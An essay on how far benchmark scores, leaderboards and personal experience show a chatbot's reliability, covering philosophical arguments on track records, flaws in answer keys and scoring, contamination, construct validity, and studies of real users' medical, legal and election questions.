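# Benchmark scores, leaderboards and personal experience as evidence of how reliable an AI chatbot is

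## What must be true before a score or a past record tells you about the next answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a computer program that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language. A company trains the model on very large collections of text, so that it picks up the patterns of language, and then trains it further to give useful replies. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also stores a vast amount of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that people can retrieve this information by asking questions. But the model sometimes presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call these hallucinations, and they can read as smoothly as true statements.

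Most people who ask a chatbot whether two medicines can safely be taken together cannot tell whether the reply is right, though a pharmacist could. A lay user, meaning someone without the expertise to judge the answer directly, must rely on something other than the answer. Marchal and colleagues, following the philosopher John Hardwig, note that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone already depends on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts.

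People mostly judge a chatbot's reliability by published scores, leaderboard rankings and their own past experience. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. Some leaderboards rank models by benchmark results, and others by the votes of users who compare two answers. Scores, rankings and experience are each either a track record or a substitute for one. A track record is the system's past answers together with what anyone knows about whether they were right.

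Lay users hope to learn from a track record how reliable a chatbot is. "Reliability" has no standard definition and its meaning varies by industry, according to *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it broadly, as a system's ability to consistently perform its intended function. For questions and answers, it is more useful to define reliability narrowly, as the share of a system's answers that are correct for a stated kind of question asked in a stated way. By this definition, a chatbot has separate reliability figures for different kinds of question, such as spelling and tax law, rather than a single overall one.

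### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other can be justified in believing one over the other. His novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them. That rules out the method by which specialists size each other up, which is to compare a colleague's claims with what they themselves believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that remain:

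- the arguments the experts give,
- the agreement of other experts,
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials,
- signs of interest or bias,
- track records.

Arguments and agreement are somewhat weaker evidence when the "expert" is a chatbot. Goldman says a quick, smooth reply to an opponent may be a sign of real mastery, but he warns that well-coached speakers can do the same, and a chatbot is quick and smooth on nearly every subject. He also shows that a second person's agreement adds no evidence if that person would have been just as likely to agree had the claim been false. If two chatbots were trained on much the same text, the second may be almost as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false.

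Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Scoring an expert's past claims seems to take the very knowledge the novice lacks, but Goldman answers that whether a claim is beyond a novice depends on when the novice meets it. In the year 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special way of knowing them, and the novice can conclude this without learning any astronomy.

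Repairs work the same way. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still see that it runs again after the fix an expert recommended. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks a medicine that works, for example, has picked it from tens of thousands.

People can check many of a chatbot's answers by trying them. A suggested setting either stops the printer jamming or doesn't, and a spreadsheet formula either adds up the column or returns an error. No such test can show whether a chatbot's account of why the Roman Republic fell is right.

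### The objection that novices cannot keep score

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that novices can rarely score experts themselves. He gives the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work well, the owner learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but learns little about whether the car needed them. Asking friends how often their mechanics recommend new pads does not settle this, because the friends drive differently. A fair comparison would need a wide sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

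In public controversies, experts cannot agree on what counts as success. Levy's examples include two questions that researchers still dispute: the effects of lockdowns and the effect of the 2008 recession on death rates. He argues that when a track record is easy to interpret, the dispute soon ends, so the disputes that remain involve records a novice cannot interpret. People who think they are assessing a record are mostly relying on the trust they already have in whoever reports it.

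Part of the answer is Levy's own concession that records help where success is easy to see. He has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, for example, but he can easily tell when ChatGPT is working and when it is breaking down. Goldman claimed only that novices can verify records in principle and in some cases. He offered no general procedure, and he observed that a juror has no chance to look up the records of rival expert witnesses. Levy's argument applies most strongly to long-running disputes between experts, and the printer and spreadsheet cases are not such disputes.

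He concedes less than he seems to, though. Lay users who can see that ChatGPT has produced nonsense can tell a broken chatbot from a working one, but their actual problem is telling a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. He is right that their trust is borrowed, because a person who relies on a benchmark score has not graded any answers and is trusting the people who wrote the questions and the answer key. That may be perfectly sensible, depending on whether those people did the job well.

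### One question, many groups

Even if the scoring is sound, a lay user who wants to apply a past success rate to a new question must decide which past questions it resembles. Philosophers call this group the new question's reference class, and they have long known that the choice of group can change the estimated success rate.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that the difficulty arises because data can only give averages over groups, never the probability of a single event. Their example, taken from the legal and philosophical literature, is a rodeo that most of the crowd entered without paying. Alfred, a Canadian former boy scout, was there. Of everyone present, 99% failed to pay, compared with 10% of the former boy scouts and about 33% of the Canadians. There is no separate figure for Canadian former boy scouts. The chance that Alfred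 failed to pay is therefore 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group is used.

The common advice to use the narrowest group with good data doesn't settle whether to use the scouts or the Canadians, because neither group contains the other. Narrowing the group also leaves fewer people to compare Alfred with, and a group whose members match him in every respect contains only him.

A parent might ask a chatbot, in Polish, how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The question is about medicine, concerns a child, needs a small multiplication and is in Polish. Suppose testers had found the chatbot right on 95% of medical questions, 99% of short sums and 85% of questions in Polish. Even if all three figures were accurate, the parent would still not have a single figure for how likely the chatbot is to answer this question correctly.

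Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that interpreting probability as a personal degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem, because this interpretation and several others each run into their own version of it. Roth and Tolbert offer some help to people who make many predictions. If two statistical models fit the data equally well but often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form a new group, and checking the outcomes in that group will show that at least one model is off and how to correct it. A hospital that forecasts readmissions for thousands of patients can do this, but a parent with one question has no such group of outcomes to check.

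### Five conditions

Using a past record to judge the next answer means inferring that the system's chance of getting it right is about the same as the share of past questions it got right. Five things have to be true for that inference to hold.

1. Someone scored the past answers correctly.
2. There were enough of them.
3. Nobody selected them, on purpose or by accident.
4. The new question is of the same kind.
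5. The system is the same.

People can misjudge a chatbot's answers in everyday use. A man asks a chatbot about a cough, follows its advice to take honey, and is well in a week. He counts the advice as a success, though the cough would probably have gone away anyway. Thomas Grundmann, in his handbook chapter *Experts*, admires Goldman's eclipse argument but thinks it covers few fields. It suits astrophysics or chemistry, where predictions can be checked, but helps little in history, philosophy or mathematics. Even where predictions can be checked, he thinks the result often stays in a laboratory and means nothing to an outsider.

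A chatbot that is wrong one time in five will still give five right answers in a row about a third of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times is roughly 0.33). Someone who tries several chatbots and keeps the one that starts best is therefore probably choosing partly on luck. Alice Huang's *Track Records* describes a simulation of a related effect, in which scientists estimate the bias of a coin partly from their own tosses and partly from the opinions of whoever has predicted best so far. Although every record was public and correctly scored, the group ended up less accurate than one whose members worked alone, because the early leaders were often lucky and everyone else moved towards them. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. Lay users do not pool opinions the way these scientists do, so only the finding about early luck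 applies to them.

A score or past record has to cover enough different questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) works this out for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The variance of an average score, which measures how much it can vary by chance, is (τ² + s²)/M, where M is the number of tasks, τ² measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and s² measures the chance variation in each task's own result. Repeating the same tasks reduces s² but doesn't change τ².

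In their worked example, an agent succeeds at one kind of task 20% of the time and at another 80% of the time. The harder kind comes up three times as often, so the average success rate is 35%. If 100 tasks are drawn in those proportions and each is tried once, the formula gives a typical error of about 4.8 percentage points for that average. Repeating the same 100 tasks, however many times, could not reduce the error below 2.6 points.

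Selection can be crude, as when an advertisement shows ten good answers out of several hundred attempts. A friend may also select innocently, by telling you about the time the chatbot identified a rare beetle and forgetting the dull failures. Selection can also make a record look worse. Huang mentions the top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions and so has a worse record than lesser colleagues.

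A traveller who has had forty correct answers from a chatbot about train times and museum hours may then ask it whether a dual national needs a visa. The earlier answers were about different kinds of question, so they may not show how reliable this one will be. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, the same agent averages 35% when the harder task comes up three times as often as the easier one, and 65% when those proportions are reversed. They stress that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

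The fifth condition also applies to human experts. Grundmann observes that awards and certificates mainly reflect past expertise, and cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A change in a chatbot can be harder to notice, because the company can replace the model overnight and keep the same name.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If a lay user counts only questions very similar to the new one, there will be few to count. Waiting to collect more gives the company more time to change the system.

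### How often it is right, and whether it is right now

If all five conditions hold and the record is 90%, about nine in ten answers of this kind are correct, and a lay user who knows nothing else can reasonably be 90% confident in the next one. Because the figure describes the system rather than individual answers, it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

A score of 90% also need not mean a 90% chance of a correct answer to a particular question. In the example from Milletarì and Kundu, the agent averages 35%, but it doesn't have a 35% chance of success on any single task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters because people can learn to avoid predictable failures.

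A good human adviser sometimes helps by saying that a question is outside their field. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) treats that ability as a requirement for trustworthiness, because a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. When a source gives no such warning, its success rate does not show the user that the question is beyond those limits.

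Suppose two people ask the same chatbot different dosage questions, and one gets a correct answer and the other a wrong one. Both had looked up the chatbot's 90% score beforehand, which gave them the same reason for confidence. To find out which answer is wrong, they would need to check each one against the leaflet in the box, for example, or with a pharmacist.

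## How is a benchmark score produced, and what can distort it?

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, lists the model's accuracy as 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. To produce that score, people had to choose questions, write an answer key, run the model with particular settings, grade its replies, average the grades and publish the result, and each of these steps can change the score.

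### Choosing the questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the hardest from a larger set. According to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, another testing company, experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access.

Test makers want hard questions because an easy test cannot distinguish between good models. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built a test of 2,500 questions called Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Scale AI offered contributors $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

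A score depends heavily on how hard the makers wanted the test to be. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a physics test that originally had 70 problems. The company removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full test and 50% on the shortened one.

### Writing the answer key

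Answer keys for hard questions are also hard to write. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked every item in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

One faulty benchmark question concerned a way of speeding up a language model, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts a word if both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a chatbot that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong.

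Some corrected items had a fault only in the worked solution, which graders ignore, so the counts do not mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. The corrections still raised scores considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer had changed. The other models in the results table gained roughly 8 to 12 points overall, and their order stayed the same. Errors in the answer key therefore distorted the scores more than the ranking, which is unfortunate for lay users because they need the scores themselves to judge reliability.

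The gain may be overstated. Zhai and colleagues found suspect items partly by looking for disagreement between models and the answer key. That method is good at finding errors that lower models' scores but poor at finding errors that happen to match a model's mistake. They also work for Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores directly with scores on the original, because the questions differ and 272 of the new ones include an image. The company had run only the text questions from the original. It grades every model on all 1,000 new questions, even models that cannot read images.

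### Running the model

The same model can get different scores under different settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Vals AI ran Fable 5 at temperature 1. Artificial Analysis normally uses 0.6 for models that reason before answering and 0 for the rest, unless a model's maker recommends something else.

Reasoning effort, which sets how much work a model does before it answers, usually matters more. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (lmlearning.cn, 2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis's combined index from May 2026, lists GPT-5.5 at 60, 59 or 57, depending on the effort setting. Vals AI ran Fable 5 at maximum effort. Someone who uses a chatbot at a lower setting than the one tested is using a slightly weaker system.

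Testers also decide whether the model may use tools such as web search, which can let it look up answers it would otherwise have to recall. And they decide how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly each time. It will pass 99.8% of the time if one correct answer in five attempts is enough, but only 17% of the time if all five must be correct. Artificial Analysis mostly reports the success rate for a single attempt, averaged over any repeats, which is the closest of the three measures to what someone who asks once will get.

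### Grading the replies

A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. For open answers, testers often use another AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can affect the score. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI both test reasoning about long documents with identical tasks, but they use different judges and feed in the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis says their scores are not directly comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made its grading more robust in August, scores rose slightly.

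With Fable 5, the biggest grading decision was how to treat refusals. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, but it has extra safeguards. Anthropic says these include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. It worried that such a capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a dangerous virus. To release the model quickly, Anthropic accepted classifiers that were broader than it wanted and that caught most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the caught requests instead.

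That is how it worked in Anthropic's own apps. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, most testers used the API, a direct connection for software, where a flagged question got a refusal instead of an answer. Testers could either switch on an option that passed refused questions to Opus 4.8 or count them as failures.

Vals AI switched the option on and published two sets of results. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures.

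Fable 5 answered 110 of the 198 questions (55.56%) correctly by itself, and Opus 4.8 answered another 74 or 75 correctly. That leaves 13 or 14 questions without a correct answer, and the two published percentages don't show which model missed them. Neither percentage is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, which could be anywhere from about 89%, if Fable 5 missed all 13 or 14, to 100%, if Opus 4.8 did.

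Which figure is more useful depends on the product someone uses. Someone who typed a chemistry question into Anthropic's app would usually have got an answer from Opus 4.8, so 93% is closer to their experience, though it describes two models working together. Someone using another company's product without the fallback would have run into the refusals, so 56% is closer. The other 44% includes those refusals, so it is not the share of replies that were false. A hallucination rate is meant to capture that difference, which matters because a false answer may mislead people, while a refusal sends them elsewhere.

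A reader who looked only at overall scores would have missed all this. Vals AI's combined index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026), which included Opus 4.8's answers, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The next version had the same issue. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 85.02% on a test of computer tasks when tasks completed with another model's help counted, and 79.03% when they didn't.

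### Averaging the grades

Chance affects any average over a limited number of questions. If a model answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability p, and testers draw n such questions at random, the score's typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 93% on 198 questions, it is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way at 95% confidence, so the model's success rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 89.5% to 96.5%.

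Vals AI prints ±1.94 beside its score of 93.18%. The ±1.94 appears to be roughly one standard error, so a reader who takes it for the 95% margin will think the score is nearly twice as precise as it is.

The formula from Milletarì and Kundu implies that running the same 198 questions again would shrink the margin of error only a little. Halving it would take about four times as many questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions were drawn at random, but those in GPQA Diamond were chosen for difficulty. The margin accounts only for chance, not for the other problems described here.

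Many leaderboards then average several tests into one index, so the score also depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of May 2026. By mid-July its score was 56, according to Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) had upgraded three of the component tests, removed one and changed the weights, so the five-point drop should not be read as a decline in the model.

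### After publication

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the text that companies use to train their models. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and would get a share a of the others right, its score will be c + (1 − c)a. For example, a model that has memorised a fifth of a test and can solve 70% of the rest will score 76%, and readers can't tell from the score how much of it came from memorisation.

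*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) says contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It discusses GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Scores on GSM8K had risen over the years, but models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same type, so part of the rise probably came from contamination. A test can also become a less reliable measure without any leak, because developers keep whichever training methods raise its score.

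A check from October 2026 looks more reassuring. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, has public and private questions. A model that has memorised the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the public score was on average 0.2 points lower than the private score, on a scale from −100 to 100.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had probably had little or no chance to train on the new public set. Artificial Analysis had just removed the 600 questions published with the first version. The result mainly shows that the public and private questions were equally hard at the start. If scores on the public questions are higher than those on the private ones in a year or two, contamination will be a natural explanation.

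Published tests also become saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. Artificial Analysis's top three results on GPQA Diamond are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. One percentage point is about two questions, so a couple of errors in the answer key could decide the order. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its index in September for this reason.

Saturation matters less to someone who wants to know how reliable a single model is. If the answer key is correct and the questions have not leaked, a score of 95% on hard science questions is still good evidence of the model's reliability on such questions. But saturation leads testers to use harder questions. In June, Fable 5 scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond and 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, both with help from Opus 4.8. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the model's score on expert-level questions.

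### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test can have a misleading name even if it is run perfectly. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A "reasoning" test that a model can pass by recalling facts has little construct validity.

Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of benchmarks across the field. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with an AI model reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

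Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but close to half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their test measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% compared results using error estimates or statistical tests, such as the one-line calculation in the previous part.

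The choice of questions can also keep a test from measuring what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The review by Bean and colleagues leaves out tests that companies released without going through a conference, including some that lay users are likely to see quoted. In a sample of 46 papers that were each read by two reviewers, agreement was only moderate. This makes the exact percentages somewhat uncertain but does little to improve the overall picture. Bean and colleagues still think benchmarks can be useful. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but object when people treat its results as evidence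 of logical reasoning in general.

Researchers can use test scores to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities. If scores on a "mathematics" test correlate more strongly with reading scores than with scores on other mathematics tests, the test is probably misnamed.

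### What testers can repair

Private questions are the best protection against contamination, since a model cannot memorise questions its developer has never seen. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private material from 20% to 40%. However, outsiders cannot check a private answer key, and Zhai and colleagues could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions were public. Keeping questions private can also prevent a test from being run. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required 30-day retention of everything sent to the model.

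Independent reruns help check whether a developer might have chosen flattering settings or published its luckiest run. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond was 94%. Vals AI got 93.18%, which is well within sampling error of that figure. Outside testers can be more or less independent, though. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release in cooperation with Anthropic.

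Updated tests such as HLE-Diamond address saturation and known errors in the answer key, but their scores can't be compared with older ones.

A test can have private questions, correct marking and independent reruns and still measure the wrong thing. Even then, a high score on medical exam questions is only evidence of how well a model answers exam questions. Testers have to check separately whether it gives good answers to a worried parent.

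## Does a high benchmark score carry over to the questions ordinary people ask?

People mostly ask chatbots for everyday advice, information and help with writing. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Those three uses accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. By July 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

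UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, puts practical guidance, such as workout plans and tutoring, at about 29% of messages. Information-seeking, such as looking up recipes and asking how to choose a health plan, had grown from 14% to 24%. Computer programming made up only 4.2%, according to the newsletter forklightning. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows that the same three uses still led in 2026, although messages about images and other media had grown to 7.8%.

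Some of these questions matter a great deal to the person asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that health came up in 5.4% of ChatGPT conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. Between 46% and 64% of the health conversations were about the user's own health.

The questions in leading benchmarks are very different from those ordinary people ask. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, and other well-known tests cover mathematics and programming. This mismatch doesn't matter for some uses, such as writing a birthday poem, where there is no correct answer. But requests for information and practical guidance together make up about half of all messages, and many of them have right and wrong answers.

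People also ask questions differently from benchmarks, which normally present the complete question at the start. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) examined 972 conversations in which people wanted practical or personal legal guidance, most often about immigration. In 31% of them, people asked for guidance only after their opening message.

### The same model with a different mix of questions

Suppose a model answers 95% of encyclopaedic questions correctly, but only 60% of questions about local rules, such as who can get a parking permit. On a test with an 80/20 mix of the two, it will score 88% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). A user with the reverse mix will get correct answers from the same model 67% of the time (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60), even though the test was carried out correctly.

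The general formula needs three numbers for each kind of question, k. Let aₖ be the model's accuracy on that kind, wₖ its share of the test and qₖ its share of the user's questions. Then:

- test score = Σ wₖaₖ
- user's success rate = Σ qₖaₖ
- difference between them = Σ (wₖ − qₖ)aₖ

Σ means "add up over all the kinds". In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 95 − 0.6 × 60, or 21 percentage points. A test score most overstates how well a model will do for a user when the test is full of questions the model is good at and the user rarely asks.

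For someone with just one question, about a parking permit, q is 1 for local rules and 0 for everything else. The relevant figure is therefore the 60% for local rules, not 88% or 67%.

Ordinary users rarely have the numbers the formula needs. Testers may publish the mix of topics in a test, but they seldom report accuracy for anything as narrow as one town's parking rules, and few people keep count of how many questions of each kind they ask. A question can also belong to several kinds at once, like the Polish parent's question about paracetamol. And the formula is accurate only if the test's questions about local rules are as hard as the user's and worded in much the same way.

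An overall score only loosely limits how accurate a model can be on one kind of question. If a model scores 88% and a fifth of the test questions are about local rules, its accuracy on those questions could be anywhere from 40% (if it got everything else right) to 100%. If questions about local rules make up 12% of the test or less, the model could get all of those questions wrong and still score 88%.

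The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT made a typical mistake about a rule that depends on who is asking. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but the law requires it only of people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. A traveller who believed ChatGPT could lose money, yet one such question would hardly affect a score on a general benchmark.

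### Why a better score still counts for something

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper that compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products made for clinicians. The general-purpose models did better on every evaluation, including one that used medical exam questions and one in which clinicians rated answers to real-world queries. Their lead on the exam questions therefore carried over to questions people had actually asked.

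Election questions show how strong the link between benchmark scores and accuracy on ordinary people's questions can be. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 150 ordinary voters' questions to each of six models in English and Spanish. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% in English and 82% in Spanish. Grok 4.3 fell from 66% to 56%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64% to 50%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. The six models ranked in the same order in both languages.

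Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The correlation between the English and Spanish scores is about 0.9. This assumes that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 63% in Spanish, as the overall average implies. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. The two tests use the same questions, so scores on two unrelated benchmarks would probably correlate less.

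A correlation of 0.9 between two tests is very useful to someone choosing between chatbots. If two models are picked at random and scores follow a bell curve, the model that does better on one test has about an 86% chance of also doing better on the other. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is still 67%. The formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. The chance is lower when the two models have nearly equal scores, and people are often choosing between such models.

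Correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are, though. If every model scored 30 points lower on a second test, the correlation between the two tests would still be a perfect 1. The six election models scored 16 points lower on average in Spanish than in English, but their ranking stayed the same. Someone who chose GPT-5.5 for its English score would also have had the best of the six models in Spanish, but nearly one in five of its Spanish answers was flawed.

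A stronger model can also have only a small advantage on some kinds of question. The British research organisation ODI built a test, CitizenQuery-UK, from questions people might ask about government services. Smaller models often did about as well on it as larger ones such as GPT-4.1.

### What happens when a person uses the model

Benchmarks usually test a model by itself, but a lay user has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the reply. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, studied this with Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to work through as if they were the patient.

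Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

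The experiment ran from August to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from the spring of that year. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

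Part of the drop in performance came before the chatbot had answered. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their rate when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

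Participants also often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and people were not very good at identifying the correct ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice people got. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

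Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted how well people did when using the models, based on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores and people's results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

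The comparison was mainly between scenarios, with only three models, so this finding does not contradict the evidence that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. But a high exam score on headaches, for example, was a poor guide to how well people given a headache scenario would do. Tests with AI models playing the patients were not a much better guide. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

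The experiment probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because an answer counted as correct if it named any one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. There appears to be no published replication with newer models. The 2024 figures are still good evidence that the person's part in the conversation needs testing too, but they should not be read as the success rate of a chatbot in late 2026.

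An artificial test can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera object that the test forced the model to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions, restrictions that people at home do not impose (*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, 2026). They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, both in an exam format and as messages a patient might write, and blame the format for the failures.

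Their objection is a good one, but a message in a patient's style is not the same as a message from a real patient, and Bean's simulated patients did better than real ones. Exam-style tests can therefore understate a chatbot's reliability by preventing it from asking a useful question, or overstate it by supplying symptoms that a real user would have forgotten to mention.

### Tests built from everyday questions

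Several organisations now test chatbots on everyday questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

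The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave outdated information as current. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, which is a serious fault if someone in Scotland asks about a benefit and gets the English rules.

Asking the same 22 questions every day shows how steady the answers are, but it doesn't make the questions a broad sample. If a model always got the same 90% of such questions right, the typical error of its score would be about 6.4 percentage points, however many weeks the test ran.

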